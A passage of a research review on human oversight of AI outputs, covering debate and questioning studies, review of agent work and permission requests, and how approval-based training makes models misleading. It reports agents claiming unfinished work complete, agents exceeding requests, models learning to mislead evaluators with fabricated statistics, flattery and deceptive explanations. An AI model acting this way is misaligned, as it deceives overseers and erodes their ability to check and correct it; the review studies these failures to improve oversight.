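|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, with the best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People questioning the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Weighted vote of people questioning the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |

People who questioned the model did better than the model alone or people alone, which is unusual when the AI is at least as accurate as the people. They said that on exam questions, they asked for definitions and facts before asking for an answer, and tested each option as a separate true-or-false question. On the stories, they said they asked for a quotation and searched the text for it.

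The results come from only four people per task, because the researchers left out one unusually strong participant from each. Participants also learned the right answer after every question, which evaluators can't do in practice. They were often overconfident. Their combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99% on 84 of the 100 exam questions, but only 81% of those answers were right.

### What the evaluators already knew

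Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the conversations and proposed a simpler explanation for the result on exam questions. People may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. Participants sent the model an average of 4.5 messages on questions they got right and 5.6 on questions they got wrong, and a repeat with a stronger model showed a larger gap (3.6 versus 5.8). If careful questioning had produced the gains, one might expect longer conversations to lead to right answers more often.

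A rough calculation shows that this simple strategy could be enough. Suppose people know the answers to a share k of the questions and guess among four options on the others. Their unaided accuracy of 57.2% then gives

k + 0.25(1 − k) = 0.572

so k is about 0.43. If they accept the model's answer on everything else, and it is right 57.2% of the time there too, their accuracy is

0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572 ≈ 0.76

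The participants scored 75.4%. The match may be partly luck, since a model is likely to do worse on questions that people find hard. The message counts are also ambiguous, because people may have asked more about harder questions. But a gain that depends on what people already know will shrink as models acquire that knowledge, and it offers little to a non-expert.

This explanation does not work for the stories, which people had no time to read. Accuracy on the stories was unrelated to the number of messages. Participants could check a quotation against the text in seconds, so the reading task may have tested the value of quoted evidence as much as the value of conversation.

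### Two tests on unfamiliar subjects

Recchia and colleagues then chose subjects in which outside knowledge would be little help: contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four two-option questions. They could question GPT-3.5, which got exactly three of the four right when asked directly. The instructions included the strategies that Bowman and colleagues' participants had recommended. Half of the people also read the model's arguments for both answers before chatting with it.

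People were right 55% of the time before the chat. Afterwards, they were right 69% of the time without the opposing arguments and 73% with them, which was not a significant difference. Accepting all of the model's answers would have given 75%. People who read both arguments did significantly better on the questions that the model got wrong, though the researchers had not planned that comparison.

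In the paper's study, each person saw one wrong answer from the model, and 72 of the 192 ended up answering that question correctly, a detection rate of 37.5%. Since their overall accuracy was 71%, they must have been right on about 82% of the questions the model got right. By the break-even formula, this amount of scepticism beats accepting every answer only if the model is right less than about two thirds of the time.

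Of the 72 successes, 20 came from conversations where the model supported the right answer. In 40 others, people drew out contradictions or worked out the answer from separate pieces of information. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would fail against a model that is consistently wrong or deceives competently.

The second experiment gave people far more time. Over several weeks, 106 British freelancers each answered 48 questions. For each one, they read an answer from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, and then searched the web for about 20 minutes. Half also received six research questions from GPT-4 to help them check its answer. For example, it suggested looking up the words that differed between two Lojban translations of a sentence about crying at a funeral.

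The suggestions did not improve accuracy, which was 73% with them and 74% without, again no better than accepting every answer. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), a shorter version of the study, reports that experts judged only 39% of the suggestions on questions GPT-4 got wrong likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Ten more people researched the questions without seeing any AI answer and answered 73% correctly. Two of the ten scored higher than all 106 participants in the main experiment, while two others scored lower than almost all of those participants.

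People became more confident in GPT-4's answer after doing their own research, even when the answer was wrong. The researchers attribute this to *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what a person already believes. One participant explained that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI."

That reasoning is not necessarily biased. Suppose a search exposes 30% of wrong answers and never casts doubt on a right one. If an answer starts with a 75% chance of being right and the search finds nothing against it, the chance rises to

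0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.7) ≈ 81%

A perfectly rational person would therefore also become more confident in most of the wrong answers. Confirmation bias would make the increase larger than it should be, but measuring the excess would require knowing how often such searches expose errors. With or without this bias, the practical problem is that twenty minutes of honest checking left people more confident in many false answers.

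Recchia and colleagues limit their conclusions to the simple methods they tested, which did not include multi-round debates. They also knew of no published experiment in which human evaluators with such a method beat people who had only advice from a leading model that chose its own side. The later experiment by Carro and colleagues doesn't settle this, because its single adviser also argued for an assigned side.

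### Quotations, length and the model's own opinion

When two fluent models argue, quotations that the interface has checked against their source give a non-expert something to rely on, because neither model can have invented them. Parrish and colleagues found that extracts helped when arguments did not, which suggests that some of the benefit of later debates came from the quotations.

The length and order of arguments can favour one side regardless of which is right. Steyvers and colleagues found that people are more confident in longer explanations, so a debater allowed more words may win by using them. Carro and colleagues gave both sides the same word limit, had them write at the same time, and produced each debate in both orders, because an earlier experiment had found that evaluators favoured whoever spoke second. The sheer length of Jain and colleagues' paired fact-checks may also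 be one reason they brought no gain.

Evaluators may also know which side the model prefers. In the debates on COVID-19 and on science, the AIs argued for assigned sides, so nothing on screen showed which answer they would have chosen. Recchia and colleagues point out that people who oversee a real system have usually seen its answer or can guess it, and may lean towards it before the debate begins. An interface can reduce this bias by presenting two answers as equals and recording the evaluator's opinion before revealing the model's. A participant in Bowman and colleagues' study did something similar by asking for facts first, which they said "helped me not get primed into believing false answers".

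Hiding which answer the model chose could lower overall accuracy, even if it helped people catch more errors. If a model is right 90% of the time, its choice may be the best evidence on the screen for a non-expert.

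## Reviewing long work by AI agents

An *agent* is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a programming environment. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), people used a browser agent to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 finished attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of those, the agent couldn't find the youth price and used an estimate. Three people noticed the estimate, but none of them reached the right figure. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price, and only two people noticed.

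An early guess like this spoils everything after it, even if the later arithmetic is perfect. If a job has 50 steps, each 99% likely to be right, and nothing gets corrected, the whole job has about a 61% chance of being right (0.99⁵⁰). Agents correct some of their own mistakes, so real jobs may go better.

Reviewers also have too much to read. Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 software developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), and 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code agents write. People often read the agent's own summary instead, but 41% of the developers said that agents often reported a task as complete when parts were missing or broken.

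Interfaces offer several ways into such work, each with its own blind spot.

| Display | What the evaluator can see | What the evaluator can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Plan approved in advance | The intended steps, while changes are still cheap | Mistakes in carrying them out |
| Live log | Every recorded action | The few actions that matter among hundreds |
| Summary with links to actions | The main results and where they came from | Whatever the agent left out or misjudged |
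| List of changed files | How far the changes reach | What the changes do |
| Test results | Whether certain cases work | Cases that nobody tested |
| Running version | What the program does with a given input | Rare cases and effects off the screen |
| Requests for approval | Single actions before they happen | What the actions add up to |

### Approving a plan

In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 crowd workers used an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The assistant wrote a plan for each of six everyday tasks, such as paying off a credit card or planning a trip to Japan, and then carried it out in a simulation. Three of the six plans were flawed. Some people could edit the plan, some could approve or change each action as it came up, some could do both, and the rest only watched.

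Most people trusted the plans regardless of quality. On average, people who couldn't edit the plans distrusted about 13% of the flawed ones and about 13% of the correct ones, so they distinguished good plans from bad no better than chance. One flawed plan put two currency trades into a single step. At least 80% of these people trusted it, even though the tutorial had explained that the agent performs only one action per step. Without edits, the agent always missed a trade. However, trusting a flawed plan could be reasonable, since the flawed credit card plan still led to the right result more than 70% of the time when nobody edited it.

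Editing the currency plan raised the share of correct results from zero to between 10% and 13%. But people also edited the three correct plans, and on average made each one worse. For a simple request to set alarms, the share fell from about 92% to 79%. Editing is therefore likely to do more harm as agents write better plans.

A correct plan could also lead to a wrong result. The plan for the trip to Japan was correct, but the agent tended to pick an itinerary that didn't match the request. When it ran without supervision, 3% to 6% of results were right. Having people approve each action raised this to between 22% and 23%, so most of them still let the wrong itinerary through. Across all six tasks, neither kind of involvement significantly changed the share of correct results or made people's trust more accurate. Both increased people's mental workload and made them less confident.

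Jain and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by He and others that transparent multi-step workflows can reduce blind over-reliance but may introduce under-reliance. *Plan-Then-Execute* does not show a reduction in over-reliance. Its closest result to under-reliance is the damage people did to correct plans.

*Cocoa* (2024) describes a system in which planning and execution overlap. A researcher and an agent share a document containing a list of steps, such as searching for papers and grouping them by theme. The researcher can rewrite a step, take it over, or correct its output before the next step uses it. Sixteen researchers in or near computer science compared Cocoa with a chat window that used the same agent. They found Cocoa easier to steer (a median of 4 out of 5, compared with 3 for the chat) but no easier to use and no more useful. They edited 28 of the 86 steps in Cocoa and spent 34% of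 the session inspecting output, compared with 54% in the chat.

Stopping the agent after each step limits how far a mistake can spread, and some participants used the pauses to remove irrelevant papers from a list before the agent built on it. However, the study did not measure how many errors they caught, so the shorter inspection time could mean that they checked more efficiently or that they checked less. The participants could also recognise an irrelevant paper, whereas a non-expert given the same pauses would not know what to look for.

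### Logs and summaries

The agent in the aquarium study, Magentic-UI, shows a running log with screenshots. People found the log long and repetitive, so Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried three shorter displays on finished tasks. These were a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short written account with links to screenshots, and a checklist of what a correct answer required followed by the agent's assumptions. Twelve employees of a technology firm used all three.

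| | Flowchart | Linked account | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers judged correctly | 9 of 23 | 12 of 23 | 15 of 23 |
| Right answers judged correctly | 11 of 12 | 10 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Average seconds | 391 | 390 | 525 |

Each display came with different tasks, which may explain some of the gap. The participants' reasons are more informative. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often said that the process looked reasonable. A flowchart makes this mistake more likely, because an agent can visit all the right websites in a sensible order and still misread one.

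The researchers then built the checklist into the log, linking each requirement to the relevant action and screenshot, and compared this display with the ordinary log in a test with 12 new people. Overall accuracy was 77% with the new display and 73% with the ordinary log. According to the published averages, people caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either display, so the difference came from two fewer false alarms with the new one. People found errors faster with the new display (230 seconds against 271), but they were also more confident when they missed one (4.8 out of 7 against 3.6).

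The green ticks beside the requirements may explain the extra confidence. The researchers ticked a requirement whenever the agent's log recorded it as met, even if the log was wrong, so the checklist showed the agent's own verdict but looked like an independent inspection. The assumptions are probably more useful than the checklist, because users can check them against their own circumstances without reading the log. For example, a family told that a price is for non-residents knows whether it applies to them.

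### Changed files and passing tests

A list of changed files mainly helps a non-programmer judge the scope of the changes. If someone asks for a new button colour and the list includes a file called "payments", they have good reason to ask why. About half of the developers in the survey said they had stepped in because an agent changed more than they requested.

Code can pass its tests and still contain faults, although test results look like stronger evidence because a program produces them automatically. In *Looks Fine to Me*, 36 people with at least basic Python skills worked on six small programming tasks with an agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a planted fault but passed the supplied tests. The instructions included a warning that these tests covered only basic functions. People fixed the fault in 28 of 71 cases (39%).

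| How far people got | Cases |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Made a general check, such as rerunning the example provided | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the fault but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the fault but didn't fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the fault | 28 |

Almost everyone did some extra checking, but success depended mostly on whether they tested the right thing. One participant who had seen the tests and checks pass said, "I assumed the solution was correct." In 79% of the misses, people rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Self-described beginners fixed 17% of the faults and advanced programmers fixed 57%, but there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

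### A non-programmer checks a small program

One of the tasks in that study was a billing program, and a simplified, invented version shows what someone who can't program could do. A gym owner asks an agent for a program that works out what each member owes. It should add approved charges, subtract refunds and ignore cancelled charges. The central part of the code is:

```
total = 0
for entry in entries:
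    if entry.status == "approved":
        total = total + entry.amount
```

The program never subtracts refunds. The owner might notice that the word "refund" is missing from four lines of code, but would have no realistic chance of noticing in four thousand. Highlighting doubtful code wouldn't necessarily help, since there is no faulty line to mark. A critique from a second model might identify the problem, if that model checks how refunds are handled.

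The agent's summary reads: "Calculates each member's balance, with support for approved, refunded and cancelled entries. All checks pass." It takes five seconds to read and sounds exactly like the request. The agent that left out the refunds also wrote the summary, so the same misunderstanding is likely to appear in both the work and the summary.

Trying the program requires no knowledge of code, because the owner knows what a member ought to owe.

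| Entries | Correct balance | Program's answer |
|---|---|---|
| £40 approved | £40 | £40 |
| £40 approved, £25 cancelled | £40 | £40 |
| £40 approved, £40 refunded | £0 | £40 |

Only the last input exposes the fault, so stopping after two successes would have left the owner more confident in a broken program. Trying one case for every rule in the request is also better than trying whatever inputs are at hand. If 2% of members have had a refund, 20 members picked at random would include at least one of them only 33% of the time (1 − 0.98²⁰). For each case, the owner should work out the right answer before looking at the program's.

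People in the study resolved 75% of the faults in the billing task, compared with 8% in the hardest task. But they all knew some Python, so they could read the code as well as run it. An owner who can only run it has to think of a case that exposes each fault. Checking balances also won't reveal some faults. For example, the program might store card numbers in a public folder, or the agent might have deleted last year's records while building it.

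### Requests for approval

Asking permission before certain actions is meant to catch that kind of harm. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most permission requests in current products show only the raw command on a single line, which is the least informative option. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code is in that script. In the paper's analysis of 290 reports of agents mishandling files, user review played a part in 105. In 80 reports, users had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request didn't make the effect clear.

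Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested plain-language requests on 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group decided on every action. For another group, a model let routine actions through and referred the rest to the user. A third group set rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

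| | Every action | Model screens first | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions approved when asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Unrequested actions blocked overall | 60% | 54% | 40% |

People who decided on every action refused only about 6% of the actions the task required, so false alarms were not the main problem. The group with its own rules did worst because its members chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved most of the actions they were asked about. The people most opposed to an action had often chosen "never" and so weren't asked, which partly explains the 67%. It can't explain why this group blocked less overall, since its overall figure of 40% includes everything the "never" rules stopped. Yan added some people to this group later without random assignment, which makes the comparison less reliable.

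An approval wasn't always a mistake. Some people may have been happy to get $12 travel insurance they hadn't asked for, especially since they weren't spending real money.

### Approval fatigue

*Approval fatigue* is the tendency to stop reading requests after seeing many of them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. That rate alone does not establish approval fatigue, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if 3% of the requests deserved refusal.

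A test with dangerous commands provides better evidence. The blog Hyrax attributes its results to Anthropic. Testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. They blocked roughly 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier stopped 89%, and its rate stayed level. Anthropic was arguing for that classifier, and the comparison is incomplete without false-alarm rates for the testers and the classifier. The decline in the testers' rate also fits the low-prevalence effect, since people who approve dozens of harmless commands come to expect more of them. Detection was poor from the start, so fatigue explains only part of the failure.

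Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of plans. People evidently read plans but approve permission requests just to get past them. However, users may reject a plan only because they wanted something different, and the crowd workers in *Plan-Then-Execute* read their plans and still trusted the flawed ones.

Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't seem to be more careful about approving its actions. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that was not significant. The figure was 70% among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents and 43% among those who hadn't. This may be because heavier users hear of more problems, although the gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much people used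 agents. All of these figures are self-reported. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval can reflect tiredness and deadlines as much as trust.

The usual remedy is to ask for approval less often. *Reframing LLM Agent Security* cites an Anthropic figure that confining the agent to a *sandbox*, a sealed-off part of the computer, cut requests by 84%. Fewer requests should reduce fatigue, but people won't necessarily pay more attention to each one. In Yan's experiment, the screening model raised the share of out-of-bounds requests from 7 in 18 to 7 in 10, but people blocked no more of them. Eighteen requests may be too few to tire anyone, so the benefit could be larger over a working day.

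When a user refuses an action, agents commonly look for another route to the same goal. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that this is useful if the user objected to a particular command, but feels like overreach if the user objected to the purpose. An interface with only "allow" and "deny" gives users no way to tell the agent which one they objected to.

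## Outputs and aids shaped to win approval

In most of the experiments so far, the errors were accidents or researchers had planted them. The errors in a finished product are those that remain after developers have trained models towards outputs that people approve of and companies have kept the interfaces that users like. This process tends to remove errors that people easily notice, but errors that they overlook can survive and spread.

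### What approval rewards

With p as the share of outputs that are right, a as the acceptance rate and d as the detection rate, people accept a share of outputs equal to

R = p·a + (1 − p)·(1 − d)

Training that rewards acceptance can raise the acceptance rate, R, by making more outputs right, making right outputs easier to accept, or making wrong outputs harder to catch. If p is the share of outputs that are right, a is the share of right outputs that people accept, and d is the share of wrong outputs that they catch, then raising p by one percentage point raises R by a + d − 1 points, and lowering d by one point raises R by 1 − p points.

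The hypothetical evaluators in the first section accepted 80% of right outputs (a) and caught 60% of wrong ones (d), so a + d − 1 is 0.4. If half of the outputs are right, 1 − p is 0.5, and hiding errors raises approval slightly more than avoiding them does. If 90% are right, accuracy raises approval four times as much as concealment does. If evaluators can't tell right from wrong at all, a + d equals 1 and accuracy doesn't raise approval. An aid that helps people tell right outputs from wrong ones therefore also improves the training signal.

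Having people rate every output would be too slow and expensive, so developers usually train a *reward model* to predict which outputs people prefer, then train the chatbot to score well with it. The reward model learns the raters' biases. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) cites research showing that people judge assertive answers to be more factual than they are and prefer answers that agree with them, and that models built to imitate human judgements favour longer answers. A reward model can also add biases of its own. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that reward models favoured vague and jargon-filled answers much more than people did, but favoured tidily structured answers about as much as people did.

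Correcting one bias may strengthen another. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that penalizing length in training pushes models towards other features that win approval, most likely agreement with the user and expressed confidence.

### Models trained on human feedback

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) affects evaluators. They used two small models, one to answer questions about long passages and one to write programs. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students who knew Python had ten minutes for each program. Training hardly changed how often the outputs were right, but the share that people approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points.

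| Task | People's error rate, before and after training | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model built for the task | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

In the first row, people ended up doing worse than a coin toss. They used the full three minutes on the questions and spent slightly longer on the programs, so they weren't making less effort.

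The trained models made fewer of the mistakes that people know how to look for. Before training, the question-answering model might start by defending answer A and finish by defending B. After training, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, so one of the few warning signs a non-expert can use became rarer. The programming model was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests of each program. After training, it wrote tangled, hard-to-read code, and some of its wrong programs passed all of the three to five tests that an evaluator wrote.

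Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code behind the experiment. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they report that the training software cut each story to about a tenth of its usual length. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the shortened stories no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model saw the question, the two possible answers and the argument, but not the story. When the critics repeated the training, the trained model chose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

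A reward model that isn't given the story can hardly distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so a + d is close to 1 and only persuasion raises the reward. Training raised accuracy from 49% to 72% with full stories, a newer model and room to reason before answering. The critics fixed only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human evaluations. They also found a milder problem in the programming task, where the software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

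In the LessWrong version of the critique, Wen and colleagues replied that many companies cut long texts during training. They had hidden the story from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to read it. Both results fit the idea that training for approval makes a model more persuasive when the evaluator can't check the answer, and more accurate when the evaluator can. The two sides disagree about which case is typical of real training. The first case better describes a non-expert judging an unfamiliar subject, but the size of the effect in these small, old models is a poor guide to its size in current ones.

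Later work found a similar pattern. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), training on human feedback raised the share of responses with a perfect rating by 48%, to more than 80%. It also increased four kinds of misleading language: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims, and *paltering*, the use of true statements to give a false impression. All four rose substantially on the Marketplace benchmark but more modestly on political questions, where weasel words rose by about 10% and paltering by about 4%. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) works out conditions under which a preference for agreement in the training data makes a model more agreeable after training. Agreement is a particular problem for evaluators because an answer that confirms a mistaken belief gives them no reason to check it.

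Aids can also be selected for approval. OpenAI's code-reviewing model, CriticGPT, chose among its draft critiques partly by predicting how highly people would rate each one. If people rate a plausible invented flaw as highly as a real one, that method will favour some invented flaws.

### Explanations written to deceive

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, tested deliberately misleading explanations. The 589 American participants each rated 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw an AI label each headline true or false, and could then change their rating. About half of the labels were deliberately wrong. One group saw only the label, while the other also saw an explanation by GPT-3, which the researchers had prompted to complete sentences such as "This is FALSE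 because...".

| Change in belief (five-point scale) | False headlines | True headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive label alone | +0.71 | −1.72 |
| Further change when an explanation came with it | +0.32 | −0.72 |

A wrong label alone caused most of the damage, and adding a false explanation increased it by a little under half. Deceptive explanations also moved people's ratings further than honest ones did, by 0.40 points on true headlines and 0.29 on false ones. That comparison may exaggerate the power of deception, because honest feedback would have had less room to move people if they already leaned towards the truth.

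Deceptive explanations were less persuasive when they were logically invalid. An explanation is logically invalid if its facts could be true and its conclusion still false. For instance, one explanation supported a headline about the American broadcaster Newsmax planning to expand with the facts that Newsmax backed Donald Trump and had hired his former campaign manager. Both facts could be true of a company with no such plans. People believed a false headline 0.35 points less when its deceptive explanation was invalid than when it was valid. Explanations had added about the same amount of belief, so an invalid explanation was roughly as persuasive as a label alone. For true headlines, the estimate was similar (0.31) but not significant.

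Personal traits gave little protection against deception. People who did well on a test of reflective thinking were not significantly harder to deceive. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline believed it slightly more after a deceptive explanation. People who trusted AI were more easily misled by labels without explanations, but explanations didn't widen that gap.

Checking an argument's logic is also fragile protection, because a deceiver can argue validly from false premises. A non-expert can see that the conclusion follows but may not know that a premise is false. Training for approval can similarly remove logical flaws that readers might notice, as it did when the trained model in Wen and colleagues' experiment stopped contradicting itself.

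The labels in such experiments need checking too. An earlier version, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), reports 1,192 participants because it also includes people who judged trivia. One of its examples treats "The black box in a plane is black" as true and labels an explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive, but flight recorders are orange. Unless the error is only in the illustration, the analysis counted people as deceived when they accepted a correct explanation.

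An explanation can mislead without anyone intending it. Masters, Gallagher and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Explainable AI* that research on explainable AI creates ideal conditions for deceptive explanations, partly because it studies which explanations people like, regardless of how informative they are.

### Training models to be checkable

Developers can also reward a model for solutions that are easy to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, did this at OpenAI with school arithmetic problems. The *prover* was a large model that wrote solutions, and the *verifier* was a model about a thousand times smaller, measured by the computing power used to train it. Training went through several rounds:

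1. The verifier learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones.
2. The prover writes solutions in one of two roles. As a "helpful" prover, it earns a reward for right solutions that convince the verifier. As a "sneaky" prover, it earns a reward for wrong solutions that convince the verifier.
3. The new solutions join the verifier's training material for the next round, so an old trick stops working.

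The game is designed to achieve *completeness*, meaning the verifier accepts the helpful prover's correct solutions, and *soundness*, meaning it rejects wrong solutions from any prover of the same kind. Unlike ordinary training on approval, the game uses known correct answers, so the helpful prover is not rewarded for making a wrong solution convincing.

Rewarding accuracy alone can also make outputs harder to check. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports a study in which 75 contractors made almost 16,000 judgements of solutions, with 45 seconds for each. When a model was trained only to get the right answer, its solutions grew longer and eventually became almost unreadable, even when the answer was correct. People made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on those from less heavily trained models.

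After the prover-verifier game, the helpful prover solved more problems than the original model, and people judged its solutions about as accurately as they had judged the original's. But its accuracy rose only half as much as that of a model trained purely for correct answers, a shortfall Kirchner and colleagues call a *legibility tax*. A later paper reports accuracies of about 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the model trained purely for correct answers.

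The researchers also tried rewarding the prover only for convincing the verifier, whether or not its solution was correct. They stopped each round when fewer than 20% of its solutions were correct, which shows that a prover trained only for approval can end up wrong most of the time. Verifiers exposed to the resulting tricks generally took longer to fool in later rounds. But a pilot study with only ten judges found no clear sign that the solutions became easier for people to judge, and it suggested that the sneaky prover's errors became harder for people to spot as training went on. The judges saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or tiredness may have affected the results.

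Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, tried to avoid the tax by splitting the work between two models. One learns only to solve problems, and the other, the *translator*, rewrites each solution in a form that a verifier can check, keeping the same final answer. On arithmetic problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translated solutions were right 56.9% of the time. Their version of the original game reached only 22.3%, though they admit that its prover may have scored lower because it had no room to reason before writing its proof.

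The translator keeps the solver's answer even when it is wrong, so about 43% of its clear write-ups reach a wrong answer. Its training accounts for this by penalising it for making a wrong answer more convincing than average. Kim and Lee did not test the solutions on people, and they used small models from 2023 and 2024. Both papers depend on problems with known answers. It is still unknown whether training on arithmetic would make a model's legal or medical reasoning easier to check.

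### When ratings choose the design

A company that chooses between two interfaces by asking users which they prefer is also selecting by approval. When Wang and colleagues compared text and graphs, people were more satisfied with the worse display for each type of problem, which was text for verbal problems and graphs for visual puzzles. This method would therefore have picked the worse display in both cases.

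Other results also suggest that people don't always prefer the designs that best help them judge answers. Students liked a layout that split solutions into subproblems, although it had the most false alarms. Citations raise trust even when nobody opens them. First-person hedges helped people catch a search engine's errors but made them less willing to use it again. Sometimes ratings do favour the better design, as with the interactive layouts of reasoning that students liked and that also helped them find errors. But a company can't tell from a rating whether a design helps people find errors or merely pleases them. If people seldom learn that an answer was wrong, they will seldom rate a display lower for hiding errors.

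User feedback can affect the model as well as the interface. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) notes that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become so flattering that it was unreliable. Chandna and colleagues have doubts about the earlier experiment but accept that training on users' reactions has produced misleading behaviour in real products. They distinguish this from training on feedback from paid annotators, whom a developer can instruct, pay for accuracy and supply with evidence.

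### Safeguards

The most direct safeguard is to test an aid on outputs with known errors before relying on it. Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues did this in *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026) for 21 automated checkers that look for faults, such as risks to student safety, in an AI product for schools. For each checker, they collected 12 to 79 cases with an unmistakable fault, then adjusted the checker to raise fewer flags without missing those faults. The share of flags that were right rose from 0.6% to 49%, and the checkers still caught all of the unmistakable faults. The test doesn't show how many subtle faults the checkers miss, or whether people make better decisions with them.

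A test with planted errors can also make a good aid look bad. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) examined 25 cases in which an AI judge had flagged an answer that avoided the planted error. In 22 of them, the judge had found a different, real error, and none of the 25 was clearly a false alarm. Testers therefore need to read a sample of the apparent false alarms before counting them against the aid.

The more serious risk is that planted errors are easier to catch than errors that have survived training. Wen and colleagues tried a detector that uses a model's internal activity. It was nearly perfect at recognising flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to write them, but little better than guessing on their own model's errors. A sneaky prover may be a better source of test cases, because its errors have already fooled one checker. Kirchner and colleagues suggest using such errors to train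 critics. The test should also include cases where the aid is wrong, to show whether people can resist its influence.

If the aid comes from a different system than the output, the two systems should be less likely to miss the same error. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time, and a checker passes 95% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. A pass then raises the chance that an answer is right to about 88%. But if the company has already used that checker to filter the answers, regenerating each one until it passes, every answer the user sees has passed. About 12% of them are still wrong, and showing the checker's verdict doesn't help the user tell which. A second checker with the same accuracy, whose mistakes are independent of the first one's, would still catch 70% of those wrong answers.

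The evidence for this safeguard is indirect. When Kirchner and colleagues used a verifier as large as the prover, it did not become harder to fool over the rounds. They suspect that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a model similar to itself, but can't rule out poor tuning as the cause. Their successful verifiers came from the same family of models as the prover, so the result is stronger evidence about size than about using another company's model. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* cites evidence that human and AI judges share several biases, so two companies' models may both favour a long, assertive answer. None of these studies compared people using an aid from the same system with people using one from a different system.

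An interface that verifies quotations can catch fabricated ones. In an example from Wen and colleagues, the trained model defended a wrong answer with passages of economic figures that looked like quotations. The researchers class these statistics as fabricated, but an evaluator wrote, "Agree! statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct." A program could compare such passages with the source instantly, but a person with three minutes and a long text probably can't check them. The trained model also picked out genuine passages that supported a wrong answer. These would pass the check, though showing the surrounding text can reduce the problem. Evaluators did well in some debates with verified quotations, but no experiment described here isolated the effect of verification.

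Finally, a company needs to test again whenever the model changes. In Kirchner and colleagues' study, people's accuracy on the same task with the same time limit rose or fell depending on how the researchers had trained the model. People's rules of thumb can also go out of date. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that an older reward model favoured wordy answers to arithmetic problems while newer ones could penalise them, so a habit of distrusting long answers might suit one model but not the next.

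Retesting takes a lot of work. To have an 80% chance of noticing a fall in the detection rate from 60% to 50%, a company needs about 385 judgements of wrong outputs for each version, or roughly 20 people judging 20 wrong outputs each. It also needs new people each time. Jain and colleagues' panel became much better at fact-checking with practice, so a test with an experienced panel could miss the harm that a new model does to ordinary users.
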